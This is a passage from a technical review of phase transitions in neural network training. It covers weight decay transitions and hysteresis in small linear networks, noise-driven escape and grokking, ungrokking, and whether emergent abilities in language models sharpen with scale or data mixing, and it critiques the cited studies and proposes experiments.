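If L increases slowly from zero without noise, the output declines from 1 to 0.25, then drops to zero at L = 0.47, where the metastable learned state ceases to exist. The output stays at zero when L is lowered again. Near a = 0, the penalty is proportional to a² and the gain from learning only to a³, so the unlearned state is locally stable for every positive L. Returning to the learned state therefore requires noise or a fresh start.

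With two weights, the loss is (1 − a²)²/2 + L·a², so for small a, the penalty and the gain from learning are both proportional to a². The unlearned state, a = 0, becomes unstable when L falls below 1. The output is then 1 − L and each weight is √(1 − L). Both grow continuously from zero, so there is no hysteresis loop.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved the same pattern for linear networks of any width. Such networks have no transition without hidden layers, a continuous transition with one hidden layer, and a first-order transition with two or more. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended this to networks with several outputs. If the inputs and outputs are suitably aligned, each independent direction in the data behaves like a separate chain, and rising weight decay removes the directions one at a time,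 weakest first. For three layers and a signal of strength 1, their formulas give the same values as for the chain, 0.397 and 0.47. The gap between the two values widens with depth. With ten layers, the learned state is favoured below a weight decay of 0.10 but survives up to 0.29.

### Is a kink in the lowest loss a phase transition?

Ziyin and Ueda define a transition through the lowest loss that any choice of weights can reach, as a function of weight decay, L. The transition is first-order if the first derivative of this function jumps. In the chain, the lowest loss has a slope of 0.94 just below L = 0.397 and is constant above it. This jump in slope is exact even though the chain has only three weights. Ziyin and Ueda count this as an advantage, since their results apply to networks of every size, not only infinite ones.

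This is consistent with the rule that finite systems have no singularities, because that rule holds at positive temperature and Ziyin and Ueda let the temperature go to zero. At a small temperature T, the chain occupies weights a with probability proportional to exp(−F/T), and its average output changes smoothly over a range of L roughly as wide as T. Increasing 1/T sharpens the change, as increasing system size does in a first-order transition. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) describes similar jumps as the learning and unlearning of features and calls them zero-temperature transitions.

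The chain's kink is not a phase transition under this report's definition, which requires a limit of infinite size. Any smooth function with two minima has such a kink where the lower minimum becomes the higher one. At a fixed noise level, a larger network would have a sharper transition only if the barrier grew with the network. In the formulas of Ladewig and colleagues, the loss barrier for one direction does not depend on the hidden width, but in Rubin and colleagues' theory, a neuron's barrier is proportional to the input dimension.

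The chain also differs from grokking because, in its unlearned state, it fails on its own training example, whereas a network about to grok fits its training examples perfectly. A transition driven by weight decay separates learning from not learning, which need not be the same boundary as the one between memorizing and generalizing.

Ziyin and Ueda suggest removing the trap by raising the power in the penalty. In the chain, a penalty proportional to a⁴ would be weaker near zero than the gain from learning, so the barrier would disappear. Researchers could try such a penalty on modular addition, matching its overall strength to that of the original penalty. If the delay remained, a trap of this kind would be an unlikely cause.

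### Escape by noise

At noise temperature T, the average time to escape a metastable state is proportional to exp(barrier/T). For the chain at L = 0.3, where the barrier is 0.014, this factor is about 1,100 at T = 0.002 and 1.2 million at T = 0.001. Ziyin and Ueda saw this kind of escape when they trained linear networks from zero initialization with added Gaussian noise. The loss first rose slowly and then fell steeply in networks with two or more hidden layers, but only fell in networks with one.

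*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, a June 2026 paper by Ibrahim Talha Ersoy and Karoline Wiesner, proposes that such waits are the delay in grokking. In ordinary training, the noise comes from using a small random batch of examples at each step. Its effective temperature is roughly proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size B, which gives

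ln(waiting time) = constant + c·B/η,

where c is proportional to the barrier. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch should therefore square the exponential factor in the wait.

They tested this on a three-layer linear network with two features to learn, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. To trap the network, they trained it with enough weight decay to erase the weaker feature, then reduced weight decay to 0.32. Networks that started at this value with random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, whereas trapped networks took about 5,500. Networks that had lost both features took more than 10,000 epochs to recover them, one after the other. In another experiment, with only 25 training examples, the test error stayed above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply towards it.

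To check the rate law, they measured the waiting time at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each and a batch size of 64. A straight line fitted ln(waiting time) against B/η with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be perfect). If the network were drifting slowly with no barrier, the waiting time would be proportional to 1/η, and the same kind of fit at these five learning rates would still give an R² of 0.91. The result therefore favours a barrier, but five points at one batch size are not much evidence for an exponential law.

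The mechanism has more serious problems. The experiment with 25 examples had a stated batch size of 64, so unless the batches contained repeats, every step used the whole training set and there was no batch noise. The barrier at that weight decay (0.0025) would also be tiny, about 10⁻⁸ for a feature of strength 0.8. Under the chain's equation, a leftover weight of 0.01 is already past the barrier and needs about 1,500 steps to grow at the learning rate used, so slow drift could explain the whole delay.

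Batch noise also fades near the state it would have to disturb. In the chain, an example changes each weight in proportion to the product of the other two, so close to a = 0 the noise is of order a², while weight decay pulls the weights toward zero with a force of order a. The same happens to a hidden direction that a three-layer linear network has stopped using. Noise added directly to the weights, as in Ziyin and Ueda's runs, doesn't fade. Ersoy and Wiesner cite a 2023 paper by Wang and Jacot on batch noise in linear networks. Its subtitle, "One-way jumps from high to low rank", suggests that the noise removes features but doesn't restore them.

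The numbers in the paper also conflict. By its formula for the loss, learning the weaker feature lowers the loss only when weight decay is below 0.295, so the escapes reported at 0.32 would lead to a state with higher loss. A figure caption gives the weight decay as 0.03 instead. The fitted barrier is 0.15, but the paper calculates a barrier of 0.003 and attributes the difference to entropy from the network's many other directions. In its equation, however, the entropy term is multiplied by the temperature, so it shifts the fitted line without changing the slope, which is where the value of 0.15 comes from. Solving the formula directly gives a barrier of 0.028, which is still too low.

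Ersoy and Wiesner predict that, in ordinary grokking tasks, a task with several features should produce grokking in stages, deeper networks should take longer to grok, and the logarithm of the delay should grow in proportion to B/η. Adding a fourth weight to the chain raises the barrier from 0.0005 to 0.010 at L = 0.1, which supports the prediction about depth. But the paper includes no experiment on modular arithmetic, and all three predictions remain untested there. Chan and colleagues' results on noise conflict with those of Acharya and Dhakal, and they don't settle the prediction about B/η.

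### A barrier made of entropy

The theoretical paper *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2025) also treats grokking as a chemical reaction, but without an energy barrier. In this account, a network with many more weights than training examples has a large connected set of weights that fit the training data perfectly. After the network memorizes the data, its weights move randomly within this set until they reach the region that generalizes. That region has higher entropy but is hard to reach from the memorizing one.

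Directed descent covers a distance proportional to the number of steps, while a random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of that number. Kozyrev infers that, if the two distances are similar, a network that memorizes in 1,000 steps should generalize after about a million, as in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Kozyrev also assumes that each new training example removes the same fraction of the remaining memorizing region, so the delay should shrink exponentially as the training set grows.

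The second argument is hard to reconcile with the measured rate. Power and colleagues measured a 40 to 50% longer delay for 1% less data, using a table of 14,400 entries. If 1% means 144 entries, the argument implies that each example removes only about 0.26% of the memorizing region. But a network that has only memorized would guess a new entry correctly about once in 120 tries, so fitting one more example should remove more than 99% of the region. Kozyrev does not calculate how much of the region each example removes and reports no experiments.

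Varying the training noise could distinguish an entropy barrier from an energy barrier. In the reaction-rate formula, temperature multiplies the entropy and is then divided out, so it drops out of the exponent when the energies are equal. Halving the noise would then only slow the random walk and roughly double the delay. If there is an energy barrier, halving the noise would square the exponential factor. A sweep of learning rates and batch sizes on modular addition, covering at least a tenfold range in the ratio of batch size to learning rate (B/η), should be enough to tell which barrier is present.

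### Ungrokking

The best evidence that the amount of data determines the favoured state comes from training a network that has already generalized. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the idea that memorizing and generalizing circuits, sets of weights that each carry out one way of answering, compete within a network. Weight decay favours whichever circuit gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorizing requires larger weights with every new example, while the general rule does not. Below a critical number of examples, memorizing should therefore need smaller weights than the general rule, and a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing.

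Varma and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the full addition table for p = 113, which has 12,769 entries, and then continued training on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they called "ungrokking". The drop was sharp and occurred at almost the same subset size for all the weight decays they tried. They estimate this critical size at somewhat below 1,500 examples, or 12% of the table, which is well below the smallest training set on which anyone had demonstrated grokking from scratch. Nine other tasks gave similar results.

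Ungrokking is hard to reconcile with a purely kinetic account, in which networks always favour the general rule and just take longer to find it with less data. On that account, a network that already had the rule would keep it. In ungrokking, the network had already trained on all the removed examples, so it did not merely fail to learn something new. This boundary is also insensitive to weight decay, unlike the one in the chain, where weight decay is the control parameter.

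It is less clear whether the boundary is first-order. In Varma and colleagues' simplified model, a circuit of strength w has a penalty proportional to w^(2/κ), where κ is the effective number of layers. If both circuits are equally efficient and their strengths must sum to 1, using half of each gives a penalty 2^(1 − 2/κ) times that of using one alone. For κ = 1 this factor is 0.5, so a mixture has the lowest penalty and the balance between the circuits shifts gradually as data are removed. For κ = 3 it is 1.26, so the mixture forms a barrier between the two circuits and the favoured state jumps from one to the other. Each circuit on its own would then be locally stable at any amount of data, as a = 0 is in the chain, so ungrokking would require noise.

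In 200 training runs from scratch with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six networks ended with middling test accuracy, including one that reached 83% and stayed there. Many more spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy, or passed through several plateaus, before generalizing completely. The six could be stable mixtures, as expected for small κ, or metastable states that the networks would have left with more training, as Varma and colleagues suspect for many of them.

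Varma and colleagues also found that accuracy changes steeply with the balance between the circuits, so a gradual shift in the weights can look like a jump. The sharp drop in accuracy therefore doesn't settle the question. The detailed measurements they report are at p = 113, which doesn't show whether the drop narrows as the table grows or keeps a fixed width. The threshold also depends on the network. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that networks with larger hidden layers need fewer examples to generalize.

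### Has anyone traced a loop?

*Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) gives an example of a full test for hysteresis, in a simulated network of spiking neurons. The researchers raised one parameter from 0.1 to 0.4 over 50 seconds, then lowered it again over the next 50. With little noise, the network switched between low and high activity at a different value when the parameter was rising than when it was falling.

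No one appears to have published such a two-way sweep for a network that groks, with either data or weight decay as the control parameter. The nearest experiment for weight decay is in *Geometry of Learning* (2025), where Ersoy and Wiesner trained networks with two hidden layers on a simple regression task. They raised weight decay in small steps, starting each network from the previous one's final weights, and compared this with training from random weights at every step. The networks started from random weights began to fail at the task at a lower weight decay than the others. Near the transition, some of them learned it and others didn't. This is good evidence for two coexisting states, but Ersoy and Wiesner did not sweep weight decay back down, and a network with random weights is not the same as one that has settled into the unlearned state.

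The clearest example of metastability as the amount of data changes is a teacher-student model. In *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser studied a single unit with an S-shaped response and weak weight decay. With few examples, its weight vector is much longer than the teacher's and it generalizes poorly. A second state, with a shorter weight vector and lower error, appears when the number of examples per weight, divided by the temperature, reaches 12. This state becomes the favoured one at about 15, but the poor state persists until 21.6. In simulations with 100 inputs, the outcome between 12 and 21.6 depended on the starting weights, as the theory predicts. The transition disappears with six times as much weight decay. Training and test error are equal in this high-temperature theory, so the poor state does not involve memorizing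 the examples. *The Cavity Approach to Noisy Learning in Nonlinear Perceptrons* also reports a discontinuous change at a critical number of examples when weight decay is weak.

A hysteresis loop is evidence only about the quantity that the experimenter sweeps. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) reports clear hysteresis in models that learn a probability distribution, but the researchers swept an added field that favoured one group of patterns over another. The two groups had formed at a continuous transition during training. Similarly, a magnet below its critical temperature shows hysteresis when the field is swept, even though its transition in temperature is continuous.

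Existing results on modular addition suggest that networks need more training data to learn the rule than to keep it, though the gap depends on how long they train. Bi and colleagues trained networks from scratch for at most 40,000 steps. These networks needed roughly 40% of the addition table to generalize, and their final states did not split into two groups near that threshold. Varma and colleagues' networks, once they had learned the rule, kept it with as little as about 12% of the table, and some trained from scratch generalized with 12 to 16% after millions of epochs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks, but most of the apparent gap may come from short training.

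A direct test would train one set of networks on the full table and then remove examples in small steps, and train another set on a small part until they memorize it and then add examples in steps of the same size. It would then repeat both sweeps with ten times as much training at each step, and again for larger p. If there is an energy barrier that grows with p, the gap between the two curves should widen as p increases and, at large p, hardly shrink with longer training. If the gap keeps closing with longer training at every p, slow relaxation is enough to explain it.

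## Do trained language models show transitions with scale?

The evidence on language models is thinner than the evidence on small networks, because researchers can train dozens of copies of a small network on an addition table but usually train a large language model only once at each size. Some studies follow one model through training, while others compare finished models of different sizes. Only the second kind can reveal a transition with scale.

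### Changes during training

In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden changes in a model's output without choosing an ability to test. They generated many short texts from versions of a model on either side of a chosen point, then calculated how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from. The score is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right, so a peak marks a point where the output changes quickly.

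Arnold and colleagues applied this method to Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved copies during training, and compared copies 1,000 steps apart. With very short prompts, such as a single exclamation mark, the score peaked near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. But each time, the output changed in only one saved copy and was almost back to normal in the next, so they do not count these peaks as phase transitions.

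They also varied the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a finished model picks its next token (a word or word fragment). For the smallest Pythia model, the score peaked near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5. They prefer to call the change near 0.5 a "crossover", because they saw a similar one in a model that draws each word independently according to its frequency. Text length could serve as the system size. For neighbouring temperatures, the score is proportional to the Fisher information, which measures how fast the distribution of texts changes with temperature. If tokens are independent, the Fisher information grows in proportion to text length, so a peak that grew faster would point to a transition. All their texts were ten tokens long, so their results can't show how the peak grows with length.

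*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (November 2025) used word statistics to look for a transition during training. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict the next character in about a million characters of Shakespeare. They ran five seeds for 600 steps and generated text along the way, counting a word as "correct" if it occurred in the training text. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-curve, and the number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then collapsed. The training and validation losses changed smoothly.

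The Hongs use the index of dispersion as their main order parameter. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. The index is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes independent rare events. For correct words it started near 1 and ended well below it, while for incorrect words it did the opposite. They interpret this swap as a reorganization of the model's language, centred on steps 230 to 250.

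The swap would happen even without any reorganization. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q). The index is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 10% to 90%, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9, however gradually the model improves. This calculation doesn't explain why the correct-word index briefly returns to about 1 around step 240. Plotting the index against 1 − q would show whether anything changed besides the share of correct words.

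The Hongs also interpret the surge of errors near step 250 as a sign that the model was crossing a barrier, as in a first-order transition. But crossing a barrier would require the loss to rise, and it did not. A model that starts to write longer words will also make more kinds of mistake, since there are 676 possible two-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter ones, few of which are words. The Hongs tested one model size and leave finite-size scaling to future work.

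### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known objection to evidence of jumps across model sizes comes from Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that metrics giving no credit for partly correct answers produce many of these jumps. Suppose a model adding numbers gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p⁵, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden gain in the ability to add. The probability of a fully correct answer is 3% at p = 0.5, 17% at 0.7 and 59% at 0.9.

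The argument removes one reason to believe in a jump, but it doesn't establish whether there is a phase transition. A continuous score can still have a kink or a jump, and a smooth curve through a handful of model sizes may be a rounded version of a curve with a singularity. Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how often continuous scores make the improvement smooth.

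### Abilities that appear at a common loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing model size with pre-training loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gives to the correct next token. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested copies saved during training on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical p of 11%. At equal loss, models of different sizes did equally well.

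All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the onset. On the two multiple-choice exams among the four tasks, the probability that the models gave to the correct choice also stayed flat until about the same loss and then rose. Performance does not jump at the onset. Du and colleagues write that it "gradually climbs" once the loss falls below the threshold, although the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes their result as an abrupt improvement.

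If the number of parameters is the system size and the loss is the control parameter, a phase transition should make the curves steeper for larger models. But the curves coincide over a twentyfold range of sizes without rescaling, as they would at a crossover. This is some evidence against sharpening, but all three models may already be so large that the remaining rounding is too small to see. Also, researchers measure the loss rather than set it, so it resembles energy more than temperature, and a first-order transition can look continuous when plotted against energy, as the melting of ice does.

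The evidence for a common threshold is also limited. The four tasks are two multiple-choice exams, a set of math word problems and their Chinese translation. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters, but these stayed close to chance on all four tasks, so the threshold is based on three training runs. Their check on Meta's LLaMA models covered question answering and common sense, not exams or word problems. The value of 2.2 also depends on the corpus and on how the model splits text into tokens.

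Later tests of a common loss threshold seem to be scarce. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) examines the idea in transformers of four sizes trained on artificial sequences. Larger models reached a low loss earlier, but late in training the loss on held-out sequences rose while the loss on training sequences kept falling. A model can therefore approach a threshold in training loss while moving away from one in held-out loss, so any claim about a common threshold needs to specify which loss is meant.

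### Two groups of runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models at each size with different random seeds. In one experiment, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds per size, the runs at many sizes split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

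The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This counts against the view that continuous scores always remove the jumps.

They could not afford to train large models from scratch 80 times, so they took Qwen2.5, a public model from Alibaba, and gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights. They then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, one of the exams that Du and colleagues used. For the half-billion-parameter version, the outcome depended on the share of exam questions.

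| Share of exam questions in training | Accuracy across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | most runs near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| more than 20% | all runs near or above 25% |

Guessing gives 25%, so the failing runs had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Every run with 1.5 billion parameters and 10% exam questions reached about 25% or more. But size was not the only difference, because the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two.

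A finite system near a first-order transition shows two groups whose shares change smoothly. Establishing coexistence would require showing that the range in which both groups occur shrinks in inverse proportion to the system's size. In the addition experiment, model size changes the share of successes, so there is no separate system size to vary for this test.

The groups can also have a simpler cause. Separate training runs are not samples from a system in thermal equilibrium, so the share that succeed may only reflect how many starting points lead to each outcome. Even a chain of three weights can end in two different states. Havlík cites a study in which changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have as much effect as choosing all the initial weights again.

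The Binder cumulant doesn't help when measured at a single network size. If fewer than a third of runs succeed, all with the same positive score, and the rest score 0, the cumulant is negative at any network size. A negative value therefore shows only that the runs form two groups.

One change in the addition experiment was abrupt. No model with one head per layer succeeded, but a group of models with two did. When Zhao and colleagues varied depth instead, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. They interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task. But the numbers of heads and layers must be whole, so no experiment can test models between two layers and three. An algorithm may also need three steps, which would produce a threshold without any collective effect.

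### Changes inside the network

Most of these studies judge a model by its output. Krakauer and colleagues would speak of emergence only when good performance comes with new coarse-grained representations inside the network, meaning a few internal variables that replace many details. Evidence could include a compressed code for the input, a new set of basic features, or an internal computation that the network reuses on other tasks. Good performance alone is not enough, since a pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic using methods its engineers built in.

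The example they find most persuasive comes from unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on convolutional networks, which are often used for images. As such a network grows, its test loss can fall, rise to a peak and fall again. At the peak, the spectrum of the network's weights changed from an exponential to a power law, which suggests a change in how the network encodes its input. The peak alone is not evidence of emergence, since linear regression can produce one too.

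Krakauer and colleagues also point out that a magnet's behaviour comes from simple rules acting on identical parts, whereas training adjusts each weight of a language model individually to fit a complex body of text. This makes a limit of infinite size harder to define. Adding atoms gives a larger piece of the same magnet, but a larger language model can fit more of its data and may learn different things from it.

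Havlík thinks that language models have genuine emergent properties and that debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss this. His argument is about what kind of property an ability is, and he doesn't predict how a curve should change with model size. An internal measurement would be most useful for a claim about phase transitions if it served as an order parameter. The change in it would still have to become sharper as the model grows, because a network can also reorganize gradually.

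### Varying the data at several model sizes

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a proper test in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and measured how many facts from the biographies the models could recall. The mixing ratio r, the share of training text that comes from the biographies, is a control parameter separate from model size.

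A model with 70 million parameters trained on 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing for r between 0.1 and 0.25, and improved steadily above 0.3. A model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies recalled almost nothing for r up to 0.3, but 80% at 0.4. The threshold also appeared in the validation loss, and Gu and colleagues found similar changes in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Longer training hardly helped at low ratios. At r = 0.2, the 70-million-parameter model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

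They explain the threshold as a packing problem. A model with limited capacity M should store whatever reduces its total loss most. If the loss on web text falls as M^(−α), the gain from one more unit of capacity is proportional to M^(−α−1). A unit spent on one of K equally common biographies gains an amount proportional to r/K. The biographies become worth storing when

r/(1 − r) > constant × K·M^(−(α+1)).

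In this simple version, the amount stored grows from zero without a jump. Past the threshold, the web text keeps the capacity at which the two gains are equal, and the biographies get the rest until the model has stored them all. With α = 0.3 and a small r, r has to rise by about a third from the first stored biography to the last if all the biographies would fill a fifth of the model, but by only 3% if they would fill 2% of it. A larger model would therefore show a sharper change if the number of biographies stayed the same, but not if it grew in proportion to the model.

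The kink at the threshold is exact at any capacity, like the kink in the lowest loss of the three-weight chain, because the formula describes the best possible allocation. The simple formula also fits the two models above poorly. If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, the critical value of r/(1 − r) should be at least a third lower for the larger model than for the smaller one, but the measured threshold was no lower. The larger model may not have trained long enough to reach its best allocation.

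The two curves don't establish that the change sharpens with model size. Gu and colleagues varied r in steps of 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger, so the change in the larger model could have any width up to about 0.1. Evidence of such sharpening is hard to find elsewhere too. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) presents the finite-size scaling form, with the number of parameters as the size, as a hypothesis. Its models range from 1.5 billion to about 30 billion parameters and come from several families, so architecture and training data change along with size. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) reports that accuracy changes over a narrower range of noise in networks with more units, but emergent abilities are not usually attributed to noise.

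Whether a sharp transition appears can depend on how the control parameter scales with size. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) studies randomly generated grammars, not trained networks. With a finite number N of hidden symbols, the grammars show a smooth crossover as a temperature-like parameter varies. A sharp transition appears only when N goes to infinity while the product of this parameter and log N stays fixed, and it occurs where the product is 1/8. Since the threshold in r also moves with model size, researchers would have to locate it at each size and plot recall against r divided by the threshold.

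Such a study is feasible for small models. It could cover models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten closely spaced mixing ratios at each size and 40 seeds at each ratio, each seed having its own biographies. The number of biographies and the amount of training text would grow in proportion to the model, up to 32 billion tokens for the largest. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, and an optimistic 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, the 1,600 runs would take about 26,000 GPU-hours. Adding a model with 6.9 billion parameters would take another 6 million GPU-hours, because the compute per run grows as the square of the model's size.

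The four small sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, might be enough. If the number of parameters is the right measure of size, the relative range of r over which recall changes should shrink across them by a factor of 29 at a first-order transition and by a factor of about 5 at a transition like that of the mean-field magnet. At a crossover, it should settle at a fixed width. With 40 seeds, the share of successful runs is uncertain by up to 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell these cases apart.
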